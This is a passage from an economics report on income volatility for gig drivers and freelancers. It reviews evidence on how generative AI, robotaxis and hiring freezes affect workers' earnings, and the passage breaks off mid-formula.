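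Koustas found a similar decline within individual drivers' first months. Average earnings after petrol and repairs peaked at about $250 soon after people started and had fallen to $126 three months later. Much of the fall was probably because people drove less often. About a month after their first payment, only around 60% had driving income in a given week.

A household that based its budget on earnings from the first few weeks would soon have been short of money, but most drivers don't seem to have done this. Among those who kept their main job, long-run spending excluding car costs was only about 2.5% higher than just before they started driving, while total income was about 5% higher. Their combined bank and credit card balances also stopped getting worse. This is some evidence against widespread over-reliance, but it comes from people who still had a wage.

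### Who has no buffer?

The Federal Reserve's *Income and Expenses*, published in May 2026, reports that 30% of American adults surveyed in October 2025 had an income that varied from month to month at least occasionally. That share was about the same as in 2024 and up from 28% in 2023. Over the previous year, 11% of adults had struggled to pay bills because their income varied.

| | Income varied | Struggled with bills because of it | Share of those with varying income who struggled |
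|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30% | 11% | 37% |
| Employees | 28% | 10% | 36% |
| Self-employed people | 58% | 22% | 38% |

The last column is the second figure divided by the first. Self-employed people were about twice as likely as employees to have a varying income, but among people whose income varied, the two groups were about equally likely to struggle. Most platform workers count as self-employed for their platform income, but the self-employed group also includes lawyers and plumbers with their own businesses, so these figures can't be treated as estimates for drivers and couriers. Many drivers also have a wage job and may have answered as employees.

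Unstable income is only one reason people struggle to pay their bills. The Federal Reserve's *Economic Hardships* reports that 28% of adults missed a bill or had difficulty paying in the month before the survey. That is far more than the 11% who blamed varying income for such trouble over an entire year.

People with the lowest incomes have the least savings. 19% of adults with a family income below $25,000 said they always or often had money left at the end of the month, compared with 59% of those with $100,000 or more. People who join transport platforms also tend to have little cash. Their average balance was about a quarter of the average for people who joined platforms to rent out property, and it fell by 15% in the weeks before they started.

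Sole earners who work full-time on platforms have no partner's wage to offset a bad month and no main job for platform pay to supplement. The wage and covariance terms in the variance formula are both zero, so their household income is exactly as volatile as their platform income. Koustas's estimate of steadier spending does not apply to these workers, because it comes from people who kept another job. If pay per trip falls or waiting times rise, they can work longer hours or look for other work, but they can't normally claim unemployment insurance, so the American government had to create a separate programme to cover them during the pandemic.

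Access to extra work is also uneven. After a job loss, the share of families with platform income rose from 0.71% to 1.18% where the main account holder was a man, and from 0.69% to just under 1% where it was a woman. People without a suitable car can't drive for Uber. A laid-off worker who lives alone, has used up their savings and owns a car too old for Uber therefore lacks both a financial buffer and the most common way to replace it.

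## What has AI done so far to the incomes of platform workers?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, has reduced demand for some kinds of freelance work since 2022. Driverless taxis now compete with Uber and Lyft drivers for passengers in some cities. The evidence on freelancers is stronger because researchers can compare the same people's contracts before and after a new AI tool appears, whereas the evidence on drivers consists mostly of city averages.

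### Why freelance sites show effects early

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou point out in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* that employment contracts adjust slowly and that most jobs combine many tasks, from answering emails to managing staff. AI may take over some of those tasks without replacing the employee.

A project on Upwork is often a single task with a clear result, such as a proofread report, so a client can stop hiring freelancers for it as soon as a chatbot does it well enough. Clients and freelancers also agree on a new price for each project, and many freelancers complete several projects a month. Because Upwork keeps detailed records of contracts and earnings, researchers can see changes within months.

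### The first studies

Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers on Upwork, using as natural experiments the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney in 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November. They compared freelancers in occupations that each tool could affect, such as graphic design or copy-editing, with freelancers in occupations where they expected little effect, such as data entry and video editing.

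After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in text-heavy occupations won about 2% fewer new contracts a month than expected from the comparison group's trend, and their monthly earnings on the site fell by about 5%. The image generators had effects of the same size. The two declines imply that earnings per contract fell by about 3% (0.95 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.97). This estimate is rough because a month's earnings can include payments for contracts won earlier. Freelancers may have charged less for the same work, or clients may have bought smaller jobs.

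The data end six to eight months after each release, when the tools were much weaker than they are now. The losses were still growing then, so they look more like Worker C's lasting pay cut than Worker B's pay swings in the first section.

In INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), Hui says that freelancers with stronger records lost more, and that each extra 1% of past earnings was associated with a further fall of 0.5% in job opportunities and 1.7% in monthly income. At that rate, someone who had earned 20% more than a colleague would lose an extra third of their income, which is hard to reconcile with an average loss of 5%. The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, interprets the study more cautiously: top-rated freelancers fared no better than the rest, and there is only suggestive evidence that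 they fared worse.

Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job posts instead of contracts, and Hasan (2026) summarises their results in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21% relative to posts for manual-intensive work. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived.

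A 21% fall in job posts is compatible with a 2% fall in contracts. Freelance sites have far more workers than jobs, so when clients post fewer jobs, each one probably attracts more bids and is more likely to end in a contract. Clients also hire without posting a job, by searching profiles and inviting someone directly. The two studies also grouped occupations differently, so neither figure corrects the other.

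Ole Teutloff and colleagues examined skills separately and found that demand fell most for short projects. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst, Teutloff and colleagues, reports that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50%. Demand for AI-related work grew over the same period, but clients wanted fewer novices even in work where AI assists people.

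### Are clients choosing more by price?

These early studies measured how much work clients bought. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, asked how clients choose whom to hire, using Upwork data that run to March 2026. They worked in four steps:

1. They took 49,610 freelancers who had started at least one contract in 2022 and counted each person's contracts in every quarter from the start of 2021, 2.26 million in all.
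2. They divided each profile into four parts: the freelancer's description of themselves, their education and past jobs, their reputation on the site, and their posted hourly rate. A language model turned the text into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to profiles with similar meanings.
3. For each quarter, they predicted the number of contracts from these parts, using all 16 possible combinations. This let them calculate how far each part raised or lowered the prediction for each freelancer, a quantity that statisticians call a Shapley value.
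4. They compared how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with high and low AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI can do or is already used for. Their scores give the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time or less, at the same quality. Audio production scores 0 and translation 0.8, the highest in the data.

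The four contributions add up to the difference between a freelancer's predicted contracts and the average. The table shows how each one changed in the most exposed category relative to an unexposed one. The percentages are approximate because the researchers added one to every count before taking logarithms, to include quarters without contracts.

| | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
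|---|---|---|
| Number of contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of self-description | −2.8% | −3.9% |
| Contribution of education and past jobs | −2.4% | −3.2% |
| Contribution of reputation | −2.9% | −3.5% |
| Contribution of posted price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

Most freelancers work in categories less exposed to AI than translation. The median exposure score is 0.22, about a quarter of translation's, which implies a loss of around 2% of contracts relative to an unexposed freelancer.

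Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients in exposed categories now give less weight to skills and more to price. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a contribution falls whenever part of a profile comes to predict less work. The contribution of the word "translator" would fall once clients needed fewer translators, even if they cared as much as ever about which translator they hired. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the overall decline in contributions follows automatically from the fall in demand. They rely more on the price contribution, which rose despite that decline.

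Their other two tests address the question more directly. First they split freelancers into two halves by how much work their skills and reputation had brought them before ChatGPT. The stronger half's lead in contracts shrank by about 6% more in the most exposed category than in an unexposed one, and by about 10% more in the final year. Then they split freelancers by price. The more expensive half had won more work before ChatGPT, and that lead shrank by about 3% more in the most exposed category and by about 8% more in the final year. The 3% difference could be chance, but the 8% difference was statistically significant.

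Exposure is scored by job category, and there are only 102 categories, so the 50,000 freelancers provide less evidence than their number suggests. To account for this, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among the categories 2,000 times and repeated the tests. For the final year, the shuffled scores produced a skills effect as large as the real one 17% of the time, a price effect as large 12% of the time, and both together 0.5% of the time. The combined pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither effect is strong evidence on its own.

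The study may also understate the losses. It leaves out people who closed their accounts before March 2026, who may have lost the most work. Its exposure scores measure what a language model can do with text, so graphic design scores 0 and most software development about 0.05. Demirci and her co-authors had already found fewer job posts for image creation and automatable coding. If designers and programmers lost work too, comparing translators with them makes the translators' loss look smaller than it was.

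Siddiq and Zhang measured contracts rather than earnings, so the estimate of a 5% fall in earnings still relies on data from the first months after the tools appeared.

### What freelancers and Upwork report

Interviews suggest how AI can push prices down. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work and 16 said it was replacing freelance work, with 13 in both groups. One man said the freelancers he knew had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but people now charged $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva.

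A woman who did marketing work said that when she asked clients why they were offering less, they told her, "I can do this with AI, too." A client can use that argument without trying the AI, so a freelancer's price can fall before AI does any of the work. Only three of the 30 interviewees described pressure on prices directly, so the interviews don't establish how often this happens.

Upwork's records of hourly pay show no such collapse. A freelancer's hourly rate typically varied by about $8 over the five years that Siddiq and Zhang studied, compared with a spread of $46 between freelancers. But those records cover only hourly contracts, which are 39% of the total, so they would not show a sharp fall in prices for small fixed-price jobs such as logos.

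The work may also be changing. Rajpal, drawing on a continuing interview study, reports that clients increasingly write first drafts with AI and hire freelancers to check and correct them, for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal gives no figures for how much less. Translators saw this change earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations. Correcting a fluent but inaccurate translation can take more care than translating the original.

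One of Hasan's interviewees, a web developer, described clients who build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing the rest takes a fairly senior developer. In that case AI removes the larger, easier part of the job, which a beginner might have done.

Upwork's figures are more positive, but the company has a commercial interest in encouraging people to freelance. Upwork (2026) reports that freelancers who do AI-related work earn 34% more per hour than those who don't, and that earnings from more complex work with AI rose by 45% in a year. These comparisons don't show that AI raised anyone's pay, since people who were already skilled and well paid may be more likely to take on such work.

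Another Upwork figure fits the interviews better. In generative AI and creative production, the number of new contracts rose by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%. Clients' total spending on these contracts therefore rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 ≈ 1.65). Whether a typical freelancer gained depends on how many people shared the work, which Upwork does not report.

### Have freelancers' incomes become more volatile?

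None of these studies measures how much a freelancer's income varies from month to month. Hui, Reshef and Zhou came closest because they had monthly earnings, but they estimated the average change. Siddiq and Zhang counted contracts by quarter, and the others counted job posts or relied on interviews.

What follows is inference. Suppose jobs reach a freelancer at random, at an average of n a month, and each pays the same amount. The standard deviation of monthly income, as a share of the average, is then

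1 / √n

so the fewer jobs a freelancer has, the more their income varies from month to month. The table starts with a freelancer who averages four $300 jobs a month.

| Change | Average monthly income | Standard deviation as share of average | Months with no job |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,200 | 50% | 2% |
| 7% fewer jobs | $1,116 | 52% | 2% |
| Half as many jobs | $600 | 71% | 14% |
| Each job pays 13% less | $1,044 | 50% | 2% |
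| 90% more jobs, each paying 13% less | $1,984 | 36% | Under 0.1% |

Losing 7% of jobs, the average effect in the most exposed category, would hardly change volatility. Losing half, the top of the range that the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gives for substitutable skills, would make months with no jobs seven times as common. Lower prices reduce income by the same percentage every month, so they don't change this measure of volatility, though they would leave the freelancer less money to save for a bad month. In the last row, income becomes steadier because the work comes as more, smaller jobs.

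Real freelancers' incomes differ from this example in ways that could make them more or less volatile. Regular clients make income steadier, while varying job sizes make it less steady. If short projects disappear and long ones remain, a freelancer may have steady pay during a project and then a long gap. Stronger price competition could also make it harder to predict which bids will succeed. Many freelancers already had frequent gaps. In Siddiq and Zhang's data, freelancers won no contract in 52% of quarters, though some had probably stopped freelancing or found other work.

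Upwork's records also leave out what people earn elsewhere. A freelancer who loses projects there but gains work from a private client would appear to have lost income.

### Robotaxis and drivers' earnings

A robotaxi does the driver's whole job. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

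If robotaxis take passengers from human drivers, the share of working time that drivers spend carrying passengers should fall first. Hourly earnings could then recover as some drivers leave, as they did after Uber's fare cuts, but fewer people would have those earnings.

Most of the available figures come from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings. They compare cities where robotaxis operate with either the whole country or the rest of it.

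| Period | Measure | Cities with robotaxis | Nationwide or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | −3.8% to −6.9% | +1.0% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | Trips per hour | −5.3% | −2.6% |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | Utilisation | −2.5% | −2.1% |
| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Platform's fee as a share of the fare | −17.6% | +6.9% |
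| Second quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | Bonus pay per trip | +186% | +41% |

The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives the hourly pay figures, which cover Phoenix, Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco, where the fall was largest. The other rows also include Atlanta. Quartz reported the figures on trips and utilisation. In January, Gridwise (2026) reported that gross hourly pay was falling in three of the five cities while rising nationwide.

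Trips per hour fell by 2.7 points more in the robotaxi cities than nationwide. Gridwise puts average gross pay across the country at $24.41 per working hour in the second quarter of 2026. If pay per trip did not change, a 2.7% loss at that rate would be about 66 cents an hour, or $26 in a 40-hour week. The gap in utilisation was only 0.4 points, so waiting time explains little of the difference. Longer trips would also reduce the number of trips per hour.

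The latest figures are better for some drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that San Francisco drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier. The median fare stayed at $16.95, but the median platform fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip. Uber and Lyft may have cut their fees to compete with Waymo for riders or to retain drivers.

The 16% rise in quarterly earnings is compatible with the earlier fall in hourly pay. Average quarterly earnings can rise because drivers work longer or because people who drive only a few hours a week quit. Drivers' hourly pay rose by 7.3% nationally in the year to mid-2026, so some of the 16% rise was probably unrelated to robotaxis.

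Los Angeles looks worse for drivers. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, uses Gridwise data to report that drivers there have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The platform's share of the fare fell by only 3.3% in Los Angeles, compared with 46.3% in San Francisco. Drivers may have done better where the platforms gave up more of their fee, but two cities are too few to establish that.

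In Atlanta, a drivers' union says its members have had lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits since Waymo launched there in June 2025. According to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (2026), the union has no combined data, only anecdotes and screenshots from members, and it accepts that higher petrol and insurance costs may also have contributed. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, says its drivers in Atlanta and Austin are "making more money" and that the company is recruiting fewer people in both cities, partly to protect drivers' earnings.

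Both accounts could be true of different drivers. Slower recruitment would leave more trips for current drivers but keep out some people who would otherwise have joined. Some of those people would have been trying to replace lost wages, and no average of drivers' earnings would include their loss.

It is also unclear how many Waymo passengers would otherwise have taken Uber. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compares 268 Uber customers who had started using Waymo's own app with 9,493 in the same areas who had never ridden in a Waymo. From the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, Uber trips fell at nearly the same rate in both groups, while the Waymo users' total rides rose by 11%. This suggests that many of their Waymo rides did not replace Uber trips. But the 268 were unusually heavy users, and people who try a new service may have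 been about to travel more anyway.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of robotaxis. Gridwise says that its comparison "can't separate the effect of AV [autonomous vehicle] service from other market factors". The five cities differ from the rest of the country in many ways, including local rules and the number of drivers. A better test would follow the same drivers before and after a launch, count how many quit, and compare the results with those for drivers in cities where robotaxis arrive later. Gridwise lists 15 American metropolitan areas with active services and further launches planned through 2028, so researchers could still collect records in some places before the cars arrive.

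As with freelancers, the effect on volatility has to be inferred. In the robotaxi cities, average bonus pay rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, while other incentives, which Gridwise counts separately, fell from $0.41 to $0.18, for a combined rise from $0.91 to $1.61. If most of the bonuses depend on completing a set number of trips, as Uber's quests do, more of a driver's weekly pay now depends on reaching the target, and fewer trips per hour make the target harder to reach. Weekly pay could then become less predictable even where its average has risen, but city averages don't measure how much each driver's pay varies from week to week.

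## Could AI make incomes more volatile before it lowers them?

The case for treating income volatility as an early sign of AI's effects on workers rests on three premises:

1. Software that sets pay and allocates work makes incomes more volatile.
2. AI carries similar methods into other jobs, or pushes people from other jobs into platform work.
3. Incomes become more volatile before average pay falls.

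If all three are true, monthly pay records would show trouble before average wages did. The argument depends most on volatility rising before pay falls. Even if AI spread variable pay across the whole economy, volatility would give no warning if it rose in the same month that pay fell.

### Do pay algorithms raise volatility?

*Prohibiting Surveillance Prices and Wages* (2025), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, cites several studies of gig work as showing that hidden algorithms make pay unpredictable and uneven between people doing the same job. The evidence in earlier sections broadly supports both points. But pay can be uneven between workers, or hard to check, without any one worker's income varying more from month to month.

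Binns and colleagues found that Uber drivers' pay per trip became predictable again after the switch to dynamic pricing, and pay per order at Shipt varied about as much as before, relative to its average. Both results concern pay for single jobs, and none of the studies described so far compares drivers' monthly volatility before and after a platform adopted dynamic pay.

Comparing a driver with a salaried worker would not isolate the effect of algorithmic pay either. Taxi drivers who rented a cab by the day also took home a different amount each night. Much of a driver's income volatility may come from having no guaranteed hours or customers, and it would remain even if Uber published its pay formula. Bonuses for reaching a target and priority scores probably add some swings that a fixed rate would not, but nobody has measured how large they are.

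### Is AI spreading these methods to other jobs?

Platform methods are moving into established professions such as nursing. The AI Now Institute's *Life Under the Algorithm* describes research by Wells and co-authors on apps that allocate nurses' shifts, set their pay and monitor their performance. A nurse who leaves a hospital rota for such an app no longer has a schedule and instead receives offers of individual shifts, much as a platform driver receives offers of trips.

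It is less clear how far this has gone. Equitable Growth's review of 500 sellers found that employers can buy similar tools, but it did not establish how many use them to set pay. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants US states to act before employers come to depend on these tools, acknowledges that surveillance wages may not yet be widespread beyond the gig economy. This concession carries some weight because campaigners have little reason to understate the problem.

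AI could also raise volatility by pushing people out of steady jobs and into platform work. Few families in the JPMorgan Chase Institute's study of job losses turned to driving, which suggests that the numbers would be small. People who lose office jobs to AI might turn to freelance sites instead, but AI has already reduced demand there for the kinds of writing and translation it can do.

### How AI could change a worker's pay

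Changes in hours are the main source of income volatility for hourly workers, and AI could make those hours steadier or more erratic. Suppose a call centre receives 10,000 calls in a quiet week and 12,000 in a busy one, and staff answer all of them. If a chatbot takes the first 8,000 calls each week, staff answer 2,000 in a quiet week and 4,000 in a busy one, so their hours double in busy weeks. If staff take the first 8,000 and the chatbot handles the rest, staff hours are the same every week.

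The employer's choice of arrangement depends on costs. Software can handle the extra work of a busy week cheaply, which favours keeping a steady core of staff. But software may also be cheaper than staff every week, which favours giving people only the work that is left over. Average staff hours fall in both cases, by about 73% in one and 27% in the other. Where the chatbot handles the overflow, pay becomes lower on average but steadier, so anyone watching for a rise in volatility would miss the loss.

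Bonuses, commission and tips are a second route, and the one where volatility could most easily rise first. An employer unsure how much a job will be worth once AI does part of it might cut the guaranteed salary and raise the commission. Average pay could stay the same for a year or more while monthly pay became less steady. If sales then fell, commission would fall too. This is plausible, but there is no direct evidence in this section's studies that employers are doing it because of AI.

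A layoff, by contrast, causes one very large fall in pay and lowers the average at the same moment. Whether the loss is transitory depends on how quickly the worker finds similar work. Noel (2026) argues in *Micro-Level Evidence of a K-Shaped Economy* that American unemployment insurance could easily handle the number of claims. If AI caused 10 million extra layoffs in a year and everyone claimed, new weekly claims would double but still be lower than at the start of the 2008 recession.

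Unemployment insurance is weaker on duration, since benefits last six months outside a recession. Noel thinks that might be long enough for a warehouse worker to retrain, but nowhere near long enough for someone whose first career required a college degree. Graduates who can't find a first job usually can't claim benefits at all, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

Displaced workers can also reduce the incomes of people whose jobs AI hasn't affected. If many of them start driving, existing drivers wait longer between passengers. A driver whose trips fall from 50 to 42 a week loses 16% of their income, but by the previous section's formula for jobs that arrive at random, the standard deviation of that income rises only from 14% to 15% of the average. Crowding therefore reduces average pay much more than it increases volatility.

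Some uses of AI should make volatile incomes easier to manage. Better demand forecasts would let a restaurant publish its rota earlier, which would make staff pay more predictable. Pay would be just as volatile, though, because the forecasts would not bring in more customers.

Faster matching of people to jobs would shorten the gaps between jobs, which steadies income over a year. But if an employer can find a qualified nurse within minutes, it has less reason to keep one on a permanent contract, and a steady job could become a string of shifts. The effect on income then depends on whether the gaps shorten by more than the jobs do.

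### Have jobs that use AI always been more volatile?

The research that seems to support the early-signal argument most directly comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. In *Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?*, Muñoz Henao and Sly (2026) divided 739 occupations by whether people now use AI for their tasks, using an index from the AI company Anthropic that is based partly on how people use its chatbot, Claude. The index showed some AI use in 338 occupations and none in the other 401. They compared the two groups' records from 1997 to 2024. Data on workers' moves between jobs covered about 300 of the occupations.

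| Average from 1997 to 2024 | Occupations that now use AI, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| Unexpected year-to-year changes in employment | 15.5% larger |
| Swings in employment around its long-run trend | 22.5% larger |
| Rate of switching to another job | Almost 5% higher |
| Hires of unemployed people, relative to the occupation's size | 15.4% higher |
| Hires of people from outside the labour force, relative to the occupation's size | 7.1% higher |
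| Rate of leaving the labour force | About a third lower |

For the first row, the researchers predicted each year's employment growth from the year before and measured how far off the prediction was. For the second, they removed each occupation's long-run trend and measured the spread of what remained.

These figures don't show that AI has made any worker's income more volatile. The records begin in 1997 and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can't have caused the volatility in most of the data. The table describes the kind of occupation that AI has reached, but it doesn't compare the same occupations before and after they adopted AI. Muñoz Henao and Sly say they take no position on where employment will end up.

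The study also measures how many people work in an occupation, not what they earn. Suppose an occupation grows from 100,000 workers to 110,000 in a boom and then returns to 100,000. Its employment is volatile, although the 100,000 who were there throughout may have had the same pay every month. A restaurant chain, by contrast, can employ the same number of waiters all year but give them very different hours from week to week.

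The higher job-finding rate also needs careful interpretation. Muñoz Henao and Sly divide the number of unemployed people hired into an occupation by everyone who works in it. If an occupation employs 1,000 people and hires 20 unemployed people a month, its rate is 2%, whether 40 people were looking for that work or 400. The rate measures hiring relative to the size of the occupation, so it is a poor guide to an unemployed person's chances of finding work.

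The more familiar measure, which divides by the number of unemployed people, gives the opposite result. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, used a monthly household survey to follow Americans in and out of work from 2012 to May 2026. In occupations where AI could affect at least three-quarters of tasks, an average of 24.4% of unemployed people found a job each month, compared with 27.7% in the occupations least exposed to AI. But the most exposed workers were much less likely to become unemployed, at 0.8% a month against 2.0%, so job loss has interrupted their incomes less often than those of the least exposed.

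Muñoz Henao and Sly also estimate how the growth of AI companies affects the whole economy. They use this formula for the volatility of national output:

volatility of output = (1 + ψ) / α × √[ sum over sectors of (sector's sales / GDP)² × (volatility of sector's productivity)² ]

Here α is the share of national income that goes to workers and ψ measures how strongly the amount of work people do responds to pay. Productivity in the sector that includes data processing is more than three times as volatile as in the median sector. The sector's growth between 2019 and 2024 raised the volatility of output by 2.8%. For example, a standard deviation of annual growth of 2 percentage points would have risen to 2.06. An increase this small would be very hard to detect in a household's bank account, and it comes from AI companies selling more, not from AI changing how anyone is paid.

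The effect could grow if ψ rises as AI spreads through occupations where people change jobs often. Muñoz Henao and Sly raise this possibility but do not estimate it.

### Two employers who need fewer staff

Whether incomes become more volatile before they fall depends on how employers cut staff. Suppose two employers each have ten staff who work 160 hours a month at $20 an hour, so everyone earns $3,200. AI can now do part of the work, and both employers want to cut their staff to eight.

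One employer cuts everyone to 144 hours in January, restores full hours in February and keeps alternating until June. In July it lays off two people and returns the rest to 160 hours. The other employer doesn't change anyone's hours but stops hiring in January, so it doesn't replace two people who leave for other jobs that spring.

| | Trims hours, then cuts jobs | Stops hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly pay per person, January to June | $3,040 | $3,200 |
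| Median absolute monthly change, January to June (symmetric) | 10.5% | 0% |
| Staff in July | 8 | 8 |
| Monthly pay per person in July | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Monthly wage bill in July, down from $32,000 | $25,600 | $25,600 |

Trimming hours produces a clear signal six months before the layoffs, but it also cuts average pay by 5% over those months, so volatility does not rise before average pay falls. Volatility would rise first only if the employer made up the lost hours by alternating between 144 and 176 hours a month. Average pay would then stay at $3,200 until July, and the typical monthly change would be 20%.

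Even the clear signal would be hard to notice at a single firm. The median hourly worker in Ganong and colleagues' payroll data already has a monthly pay change of 9%, so a change of 10.5% would look ordinary. The signal also disappears in July, when the eight remaining staff have steady pay again. A study that covers only continuing jobs would leave out the two who were laid off.

The hiring freeze doesn't change any current employee's pay. It hurts the two people the employer would otherwise have hired, who never appear in its payroll. If they drive for Uber while they look for work, their unstable income appears in Uber's records. If they live with their parents and earn nothing, their income stays at zero and so isn't volatile.

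A freeze can even raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. If the two people who left were juniors on $2,400 a month, the average would rise from $3,040 to $3,200.

### What has happened to young workers

American payroll records look more like the hiring freeze. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed data from ADP, a large payroll company, on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared each group's employment with its November 2022 level.

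Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample has grown.

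The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed. If employers had been laying off young workers to replace them with AI, the rate should have risen in exposed occupations. Fewer departures mean fewer interruptions to pay, so young people who already had a job may have had steadier incomes than before.

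Base pay changed little. Among people who stayed with the same employer, it grew slightly more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for both older and younger workers. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that employers may be reluctant to change wages in the short run, or that AI may raise wages in some jobs and lower them in others.

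A rise in volatility would not appear in the data. The main sample covers only full-time employees, which leaves out platform contractors and the part-timers whose hours tend to vary most. A check that added part-time and temporary workers found similar employment trends but did not measure how their pay varied. The pay figures also exclude bonuses, overtime, commission and tips. If a salesperson with a $3,000 salary sees their commission fall from $1,000 to $500, they lose an eighth of their total pay, but the recorded figure stays at $3,000.

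It is also uncertain how much of the 19% gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive. Four facts bear on the cause:

- **Education.** Exposed jobs employ more graduates. In regressions that compare the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the gap for young workers is about 18 percentage points. It halves to 9 after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. That could mean that something else has hurt graduates, or that AI affects them most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
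- **Earlier trends.** *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), which compares unemployment risk across occupations, makes the case in its title. Exposed occupations also boomed during the pandemic, so some later decline was likely. In the ADP data, however, the boom had unwound by late 2022, and the gap then kept widening for more than three years.
- **Other data.** Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in the ADP data but only 2 in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from chance.
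- **Measurement.** Exposure scores depend on who or what does the scoring. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure when three AI models rated the same tasks.

Ahn and Carollo's household survey, which avoids ADP's bias towards large firms, also points to weaker hiring. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen by 1.4 percentage points in the most exposed group, which is about 4% of the labour force, and by about 0.4 points in the less exposed half of the scale. Most of the difference comes from unemployed people taking longer to find work. Job losses in the most exposed group also edged up, but by much less.

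At a job-finding rate of 24% a month, the average spell of unemployment lasts a little over four months. If the rate fell to 20%, the average spell would last five. Slower hiring makes each loss of income longer without making losses more frequent, so its effect is more like Worker C's lasting cut than Worker B's swings. Ahn and Carollo saw some recovery in hiring for exposed workers in the first half of 2026.

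They also found that before chatbots such as ChatGPT, wages grew faster in more exposed occupations. Exposure one standard deviation higher, a typical-sized difference between workers, went with annual wage growth about 0.8 percentage points faster. That advantage has since halved. The same difference in exposure also went with about 45 extra minutes of work a week, a gap that has since shrunk by about eight minutes. These are averages, so hours could have become less steady without changing them much. Still, slower hiring and slower wage growth are already visible in the data, and a rise in volatility is not. This is evidence against volatility coming first, but it is weak because neither study looked for volatility.

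### What models of automation and income risk predict

Workers can't buy insurance against AI making their skills less valuable, so they can cover this "uninsured risk" only with their own savings. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models an economy in which households are either low-skilled or high-skilled and can move between the two groups at any time. In the model, automation reduces low-skilled pay and raises high-skilled pay. Bayraktar also assumes that automation makes moves into the low-skilled group more common than moves out of it.

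He calculates two scenarios. In the adverse one, AI displaces a lot of low-skilled work and makes existing equipment obsolete quickly. In the other, AI brings larger productivity gains, displaces less low-skilled work and makes equipment obsolete more slowly. The amounts below are in the model's own units, so only the comparisons matter.

| | No automation | Adverse scenario | Productivity-led scenario |
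|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled labour income | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| High-skilled labour income | 1.12 | 1.59 | 2.12 |
| High-skilled income as a multiple of low-skilled | 1.7 | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| Average consumption | 1.25 | 0.61 | 1.47 |

The multiples, calculated from Bayraktar's figures, show how much a household's income changes when it moves between the groups. Those changes become much larger in both scenarios, but average consumption halves in one and rises by 18% in the other. In this model, policymakers could not tell from a rise in income risk whether average living standards were about to fall. A rise in risk would be a better guide to hardship at the bottom, because low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17% less even in the productivity-led scenario.

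The results depend heavily on assumptions about skills. If automation helped people move up instead of down, average consumption at the adverse scenario's level of automation would be almost twice as high. Bayraktar also compares economies that have finished adjusting, so his model can't show whether volatility or average income changes first.

The speed of the change is the subject of Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*. He keeps the number of jobs that AI eventually displaces the same and varies how quickly it happens. Displaced workers have to retrain in a system with limited places. The number who finish retraining in a year is

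M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

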